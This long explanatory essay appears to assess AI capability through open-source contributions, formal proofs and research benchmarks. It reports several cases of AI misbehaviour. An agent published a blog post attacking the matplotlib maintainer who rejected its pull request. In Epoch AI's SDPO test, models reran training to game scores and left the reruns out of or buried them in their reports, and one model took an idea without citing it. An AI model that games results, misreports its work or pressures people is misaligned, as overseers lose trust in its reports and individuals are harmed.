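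Pull requests written by people are accepted more often than those written by AI agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an early comparison that found this within the same popular projects. It also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who compared pull requests made with Claude Code with ones that the same people had written for the same projects without it. The ones made with Claude Code were also less likely to be merged. The second comparison is more informative because it rules out the possibility that agents' users are worse programmers.

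A pull request may be rejected for reasons other than bad code, such as reviewers abandoning it or someone else fixing the bug first. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. A merge can be just as uninformative, since another study it cites found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. People who run an agent on their own project can merge its work without reading it.

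Acceptance also varies greatly with how often a project has merged agents' work before. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 941 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Each extra ten percentage points in a project's earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.3, after adjusting for other features the study measured. Some projects may trust agents more, have easier code, or have users who give agents better instructions. In any of these cases, the same agent could look much more capable just because of the projects it worked in.

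### The flaws in PHP

In 2026 AI helped find two flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using models from OpenAI and Google.

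This was harder than a SWE-bench problem because the researchers had to work out where to look without a bug report. But people chose the target and worked with the models. Calif used models that anyone could buy and considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains why they had not fixed it. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use it to run code, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. One might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus, and the few people who knew that part of PHP well had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted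 for months.

Calif's researchers had a working attack within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, but the repair took two months and required major changes to PHP's core. Meanwhile, the companies had to keep the flaws secret from attackers. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, praises much of their cooperation but says it broke down just before the release. The AI-assisted work settled the argument over how serious the old flaw was, but the case is little evidence that an AI could do a maintainer's job of choosing among imperfect repairs and coordinating everyone affected.

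### Rebuilding video games

AI has done more of the work in decompilation, which means reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program. Fans decompile old video games to study them, preserve them or run them on new machines. In the strictest kind, matching decompilation, a standard tool turns the reconstructed code back into a program, which must be identical to the original, instruction by instruction. A computer can check this exactly, but according to an account quoted by Willison, a good match should also read like code a programmer of the period could plausibly have written.

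Groups of volunteers used to take years to match a game of moderate size. The website decomp.dev hosted tools for this work and showed how much of each game the volunteers had finished. On October 15, 2026, its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that the site would close. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as saying that recent models such as Astra are much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, and that AI can greatly speed up decompilation with guidance and review.

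Encounter objected to how people used AI. Some copied unfinished projects, completed the copies with AI and released them without helping the original volunteers. Encounter calls these copies "hostile forks" (a fork is a copy of a project that someone develops separately). In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter adds that some projects avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons, while others use it but don't want contributions from people who haven't checked the code. Many volunteers wanted to understand how a game worked, and nobody needs to understand it to complete a copy automatically.

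If an AI made a hostile fork of an open-source game and it attracted thousands of players, the fork would count as a new project that others use. But the AI might have skipped most of the judgement and all of the cooperation that such a project normally takes, because the original volunteers had already chosen the game, organised the work and written much of the code. Counting users would therefore give the AI credit for the volunteers' decisions.

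### Bad reports and an angry agent

Poor contributions also take up maintainers' time. The curl project, whose program for transferring data over the internet runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of reports, many written by AI, about flaws that did not exist. He wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real flaw. If checking a report took an hour, the project would have spent more than twenty hours for each real flaw it found, compared with two hours if half the reports had been correct.

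Stenberg accepts some AI-assisted reports. In 2025 he praised Joshua Rogers, a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real faults in curl. Rogers had checked the results before sending them, unlike many of the people who sent reports in the hope of payment.

Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that funded the PHP audit, requires such checking. According to OpenAI, security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative* lists curl among the first participants. Trail of Bits, a security firm, cleared dozens of engineers' schedules for the work. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports across 19 projects in the first week. The firm says the models produce a "firehose of security findings" that mixes real flaws with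 plausible mistakes. The 64 pull requests are therefore the joint work of the models and the engineers.

In February 2026 an AI agent opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers and required a person to take responsibility for AI-written code. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology. The agent's owner was anonymous, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of this the owner had directed.

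In a count of merged pull requests, this would be one refusal among thousands and would look the same as one the agent had accepted politely. But the blog post is better evidence than the code of whether the agent could work with people.

### What an accepted contribution proves

Programs far simpler than language models have contributed to open source for years. GitHub's Dependabot checks projects for outdated components and opens pull requests that raise the version numbers. Maintainers have merged huge numbers of them, and nobody thinks Dependabot is generally intelligent. If any merged pull request counts, an AI can meet the criterion without understanding the code it changes. A narrow program is nearly as likely as a general one to have a trivial change merged, so the merge is very weak evidence of general intelligence.

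A capable system can also fail this test. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-written contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A perfect patch from an AI that disclosed its authorship would break that rule. An AI that hid its authorship might get the same patch merged, but the test would then reward deception.

Requiring larger contributions only partly improves the test. Large changes show more skill than spelling corrections, but a good maintainer often prefers a short patch to a long one, and sometimes the best contribution is to persuade others that a new feature isn't needed. A contribution's difficulty is a better guide to skill than its length, but the judge still has to know who found the problem, who chose the approach and how many failed attempts a person discarded before submitting the successful one.

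METR's method could be extended into a more demanding test. Maintainers of several unrelated projects would agree to review work without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. Human and AI contributors would get the same tasks, including vague ones such as "make this easier for beginners", and could revise their work after criticism. The testers would record how many hours maintainers spent on each contributor and check a year later what had happened to the code. A 2026 study by Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that developers change AI agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes fix bugs.

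A one-year trial would still be weak evidence that a system could maintain a project for a decade. But it could test some of a maintainer's work by requiring the system to review other people's pull requests and explain to them why it rejected any.

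## Proving new theorems as a test

Proving theorems is a more objective test than contributing to software, because a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of opinion, and a proof assistant can check it. A maintainer can reject working code because it is clumsy or because nobody wants the feature. But theorems differ enormously in difficulty and importance, which a proof assistant doesn't measure, and people may have done much of the work on a proof credited to an AI.

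### From lemmas to famous problems

Proving a new theorem can be a small achievement. Most mathematics papers contain lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove the main result, and an expert may prove a routine lemma in an afternoon.

Other theorems answer questions asked long ago. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand of these, and Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. Some stayed open for decades only because few people tried them. Others are famous, and specialists have published many partial results on them, so their age is good but not conclusive evidence that they are hard. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a small change in existing methods that everybody had missed may solve even a famous problem.

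A system can also write a formal version of an existing proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. The model followed a 1995 account of that proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof.

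Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. An earlier formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took people about 20 years of work in total. Formalising a proof is difficult because it means filling in every step that experts skip. But the theorem and the main ideas already exist, so a system that could do only this would not be proving new theorems.

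### What a proof assistant guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms, but it may not be the theorem people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it.

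People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would not accept any proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ alone, so it could never equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and Lean would accept a very short proof unrelated to Wiles's.

An expert can usually catch such errors when the statement is short, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement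 is right is Axiom's proof of it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

Lean code may also cover only part of a result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written with AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

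Proof assistants are programs, so they can have bugs. Lean checks every proof with a small core program, the kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent do this unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Breitner's remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Aaronson notes that by November 20 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

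### The Aletheia scale

Even a correct proof of the right statement may be trivial, or mostly the work of the people who used the AI. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose grading AI-assisted results separately for autonomy and significance. Their team at Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an AI system that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it and revises it until the proof passes or the system runs out of attempts.

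The scale has three levels of autonomy. At level H, people produce the core mathematics and the AI helps with tasks such as literature searches or routine proofs. At level C, both contribute something essential. At level A, the AI produces all the core mathematics, though people may still choose the question, write the paper and correct minor inaccuracies.

| Significance | What the result is like |
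|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty | An olympiad problem or an exercise for a doctoral student |
| 1. Minor novelty | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2. Publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3. Major advance | Publishable in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation |

Level 2 covers most papers that professional mathematicians write. Feng and colleagues made it this broad to avoid disputes over how to rank human research. They also insist that only experts in the field can judge a result's significance, even when a machine can check that it is correct.

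In December 2025 Aletheia attempted the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. It returned 212 answers that it labelled possibly correct. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question. A proof assistant would not have caught the 50 misreadings if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

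Nine of the 13 were not new either. In five cases Aletheia found that somebody had already published a solution. In four others it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature, in one case in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. It apparently proved something new on the remaining four problems, but experts judged that none of these results was enough for a research paper. Feng and colleagues graded three of them A0 and one, on Erdős problem 1051, A1.

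Aletheia also produced a result that the researchers graded A2. Some of the researchers had been calculating certain constants in arithmetic geometry but didn't know how to find all of them. Aletheia found a general method using techniques from a different branch of mathematics, which they did not know well. People wrote the paper on the result.

In February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. They thought AI's successes came from clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity, though they accepted that creativity is hard to define.

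### First Proof

In a test called First Proof, a team of eleven people chose ten lemmas whose proofs were in their own unreleased papers, and gave AI companies and anyone else one week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together, AI systems seemed to have solved as many as eight at least partially.

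The best publicly available models had proved only two in the team's own trials. Amateurs and mathematicians who connected several models proved one more. The companies may have had better models or harnesses, or their mathematicians may have helped. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not verify this.

The mathematician Daniel Litt complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some proofs overstated a published result or had a crucial mistake buried in a long calculation. A researcher who needed one of the lemmas would still have had to do part of the work, sorting the good proofs from the bad ones.

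In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves so that companies could not add human help during the test. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems had at least one submission with a passing grade. These lemmas are suitable for testing AI as a research assistant, but the people who set them knew that each had a short proof, whereas a system working on an open problem cannot be sure that one exists.

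### Obscure and famous Erdős problems

In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which had been open for 80 years. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The system found that some arrangements have more such pairs than his proposed limit allows.

Bloom had criticised the use of his website to measure AI's progress, because many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He considers the unit-distance conjecture an exception. It was famous in its field and the subject of many papers, so he calls AI's solution a watershed.

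Announcements like this are a poor basis for estimating how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed the problems: companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose the cost, and outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the AI or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Bloom and Epoch AI's Adamczewski designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these problems. They fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance, choosing ones whose solutions would interest many specialists and merit publication in a high-level journal. Each AI gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

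This low score is compatible with the major results of 2026. A system may find an argument but fail to formalise it because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. The benchmark also allows only a small budget. OpenAI's system for the Navier-Stokes problem produced about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text). Even at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $130,000, more than 400 times the benchmark's limit. Astra's 3% measures what one modest attempt can do, whereas companies have announced results from large efforts on problems they chose themselves.

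### The Navier-Stokes problem

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether these equations allow the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow to grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof, along with a Lean version, that they do when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result was "not without controversy".

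By OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents working at once reached the result in 88 hours. But Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on similar questions for about a year, with help from several AI models. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into how external forces make fluids break down. Buckmaster dates their key results on related equations to August 15, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

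OpenAI said it started work on the Clay Institute's prize problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of them, and tried several. It denies any ties to the other research, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Even if that is right, the rumour helped by giving OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on problems that might otherwise have looked hopeless. Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't count this help, because people can choose the question without lowering the result's level of autonomy. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

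### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities for the numbers up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, for the numbers up to n, the difference between the estimate and the actual count never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Aaronson notes that AI had recently proved a weaker version, which already had most of the same consequences for number theory.

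On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Anthropic's Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader family of statements. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and dates the work from October 6 to November 16. The work started from a related OpenAI result and an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting.

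Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified case, and guided the work to a setting where they might work together again. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there. The argument chains together many copies of one mathematical transformation, and Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. He admits he is not an expert in some of the mathematics used near the end.

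This fits level C better than level A. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But Alpöge's account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody has shown what Claude would have done without him, or with a less expert partner.

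Alpöge published the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. He had an English version of more than 250,000 pages but considered it unreadable. The day after he published it, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their four checks match questions that Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

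They first confirmed that the formal statement was right. This was relatively easy because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. To check that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that this statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's library.

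Finally, several programs checked the proof itself, including Lean's own kernel and independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche (which Breitner wrote) and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The programs checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, so malicious instructions hidden in the 17.4 million lines could not have affected the result.

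These checks settle correctness far more firmly than a referee could for a proof of this length. A second proof attempt released the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, had no such checks, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Nobody had found an error in Alpöge's proof, though few people could say much about how it worked.

There is also less reason than with most announced results to suspect that a company picked the Riemann hypothesis because it happened to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks people named it in advance more often than any other mathematical result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, still expected a solution around 2035.

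### Grading the record

Feng and colleagues graded the results in the first two rows of this table. The other grades are based on their definitions and the published accounts, and specialists might grade those results differently.

| Result | Date | Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1051 | December 2025 | A | 1 |
| Constants in arithmetic geometry | By February 2026 | A | 2 |
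| First Proof's lemmas, round one | Early 2026 | A by Google's account; unclear for OpenAI | 0 or 1 |
| Unit-distance conjecture | May 2026 | A, as OpenAI announced it | 3 |
| Navier-Stokes breakdown | September 2026 | A, if OpenAI's account is complete | 3 or 4 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | C | 4 |

Fermat's Last Theorem is not in the table because the scale grades new mathematics, and formalising an old proof creates none. People posed the questions in all the other cases, so those cases don't test the separate ability to invent a conjecture worth proving.

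The entries for autonomy are the least certain, and researchers can't easily settle them by repeating the work. To find out whether Claude needed Alpöge's hints, they would have to give the problem to a copy that had never seen the solution, and future models will probably have read about it. An older model without internet access might work, but a single failure wouldn't show that the hints were essential, because the same system might succeed on another attempt or with a larger budget. Fixed benchmarks such as FrontierMath Erdős are much stronger evidence of what AI can do alone, though weaker evidence of what it can achieve at its best.

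### Whether a proof must give understanding

Some philosophers deny that the release of November 20 is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and others could then learn those ideas and build on them. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they could in principle check each step themselves.

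Ordinary proofs have gaps and often small mistakes. The usual explanation for why mathematicians can still trust them is that someone could, with enough effort, turn them into complete formal proofs. On this view, formal proof is the ideal, and Alpöge's code meets it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-written formal proofs is a reason to adopt a different ideal, in which a proof must be intelligible and shareable and give people understanding.

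One reply is that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checkers, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the Riemann hypothesis. But people who run them are trusting software and hardware instead of following an argument, so De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies differently in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas about what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The precedent is only partial, though, because people wrote each part of that proof and so somebody had understood each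 part, while in November nobody had understood all the parts of Alpöge's.

Nguyen was responding to a declaration that Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published on September 11 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but object that AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks, which may harm mathematics. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises their reasoning. Solving problems is a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. A famous problem was a useful landmark because its solution usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. If companies race to determine whether statements are true or false, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching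 gain in understanding.

Litt similarly says that mathematicians' job is to understand things, so if superintelligent machines wrote a library containing every possible proof, mathematicians would be excited and start reading.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that the AI lacks intelligence. Suppose someone publishes a readable account of the Riemann proof in 2028. By De Toffoli and Duede's standard, mathematicians would then have a proof they had lacked. But the new account wouldn't change how intelligent the system was when it helped find the argument in 2026. Whether people understand its work depends partly on how much effort they put into reading it. By late November, Luke Sernau and others had already produced a version of about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). That is less than half a percent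 of the original length.

People have also accepted mathematical results that came without explanations. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas in the early twentieth century, mostly without proofs, and later mathematicians spent decades working out why they were true. The missing explanations were a problem for mathematics, but people don't take them as a sign that he was unintelligent. A test of intelligence therefore shouldn't require that humans understand the proof, even though mathematics can reasonably require it.

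A more reasonable question is whether the system understands what it has proved. If a program found proofs by trying vast numbers of steps and using Lean to reject the failures, its successes would be weak evidence that it could reason about anything else. Alpöge's account suggests the system did more than this, since choosing the length of the chain was a decision about the structure of the whole argument. Researchers could test its understanding more directly by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which step would fail, or by asking it to adapt the argument to a related unsolved problem. Its answers could be wrong in ways that a finished Lean proof cannot, so they would reveal more about what it understands.

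## Carrying out research independently as a test

In its best-known mathematical work of 2026, AI answered questions that people had posed, including the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers usually have to find their own questions, and they seldom have a program to check their answers. Some definitions of AGI therefore require a system that can do research from beginning to end.

### The steps of research

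A research project involves at least six kinds of work: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis (in mathematics, a conjecture), designing a way to investigate it, carrying out the investigation, judging the result, and persuading other people that it is right and worth knowing. The middle steps usually repeat. *ResearchGym* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes them as a loop of proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, running tests and revising beliefs in light of the results.

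| Step | Patch for a reported bug | Proof of a known conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Done by the person who reported the bug | Done by whoever posed the conjecture |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guess what causes the bug | Guess intermediate results that could lead to a proof |
| Designing the work | Choose where and how to change the code | Choose a strategy |
| Doing the work | Write the code | Fill in every step |
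| Judging the result | Automated tests catch many mistakes | A proof assistant catches every invalid step |
| Persuading others | A maintainer has to want the change | A checked proof settles correctness, but someone has to explain why it matters |

Writing patches and proving theorems give a system plenty of practice at the middle steps of research, but little at choosing a question or judging a result without a checker. When an experiment fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, the experiment may have been too small, or the equipment may be faulty, and the researcher has to work out which.

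Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of this kind of judgement called SciResearch-Eval. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a program that simulates how heat passes through it, the data from one experiment and a budget for four more. It has to estimate properties such as conductivity and state how uncertain it is. In some versions the simulator leaves out real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint in the sample, and nobody tells the agent. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in those versions at their default settings.

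The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that in some projects at AI companies, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Definitions that require discovery

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long said that an AGI should invent its own hypotheses or conjectures about science as well as prove existing ones. A record of proofs does not meet this criterion. As an example, he asks whether a system could have invented Go, a board game that AI plays better than any person. He also expects an AGI to perform consistently across all cognitive tasks.

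Inventing conjectures is easy if they don't have to be interesting. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Some were good enough for mathematicians to work on, and Fan Chung published a proof of one in 1988, but nobody considered Graffiti a general intelligence. Hassabis's criterion therefore needs a standard for how good the conjectures must be, and experts may need years to find out whether a conjecture leads to further results.

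The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett goes further and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. In a 2025 overview of the field, he compares definitions of intelligence and settles on one based on adaptation. Science is a demanding case of adaptation because a scientist has to decide what to find out with limited time and equipment, and change course when the evidence doesn't support a hypothesis. Bennett's view is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but the designer of an ARC-AGI game makes sure that there is a goal and a way to reach it, while a scientist has no guarantee of either.

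By Bennett's definition, an AI that fixes reported bugs and proves other people's conjectures would be an excellent assistant, but not necessarily a scientist. The term "artificial scientist" also doesn't specify which scientists the AI should be compared with, since a competent doctoral student and Albert Einstein are both scientists.

### Could anyone run the 1911 test?

Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* describes an interview in Bangalore on February 17, 2026, in which Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." By May he was describing a version in which the training data stops before 1905 and the system must derive special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory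 of space and time. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he said that current systems "clearly can't" do this.

Mentat also reports that a hobbyist has already run the 1905 version, so people can attempt such a test. Getting a convincing result is harder, first because of the data. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what companies use to train their best models, so a failure might show only that the system had too little to read. A success might come from a leak, because scanned books can have modern introductions or wrong dates, and a few sentences about curved space could reveal the answer. Companies also refine their models on exercises that people or other models wrote recently, and a system trained without any of these might be too clumsy to do physics.

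The exact cut-off matters too. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In September 1911 he published a prediction that the sun bends starlight by about half the amount that general relativity gives. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory allows. A system that had read everything up to December 1911 would already have the question, the main clue and a first attempt at the answer.

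The prompt could help the system just as much. "Find something important that physics has got wrong" lets the system choose the question. "Explain the orbit of Mercury" gives it the question, and "describe gravity using the geometry of curved spaces" also gives it the central idea. A system that succeeded only with the third prompt would have done very hard mathematics but would not have made Einstein's discovery.

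Testers would also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If each attempt has a chance p of producing the right theory, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right theory on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts finds it is more than 99.99%. But the attempts would also produce thousands of wrong theories, and testers who picked out the right one would be using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. The system should have to choose its own best theory, and say what observation would support it, before anyone looks at the answer.

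Even then, one success could come from a habit that happened to suit the problem. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. A system that always proposed a new planet would pass a test based on what was known in 1845 and fail one based on what was known in 1911. Testers would need several discoveries from different periods, including some where the boldest theory was wrong.

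### Rediscovering a recent method

Tests based on recent discoveries avoid the shortage of old text, because people keep making discoveries after a model's training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, built by Epoch AI. It uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers published SDPO after the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 ended.

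Epoch AI told each model to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Nobody gave them the idea behind SDPO, so they had to come up with their own, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

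Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

Such a test quickly goes out of date, because newer models may have been trained on the answer. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably read about SDPO in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without saying where the idea came from. It still did not match the original, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

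The comparison is harsh in that Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, while most new training techniques people try presumably do not. Nobody knows how often a capable human team with the same brief and computing power would match SDPO.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Owen and Bye's models had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set questions that were more open-ended, taken from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

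For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed both papers as referees would and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

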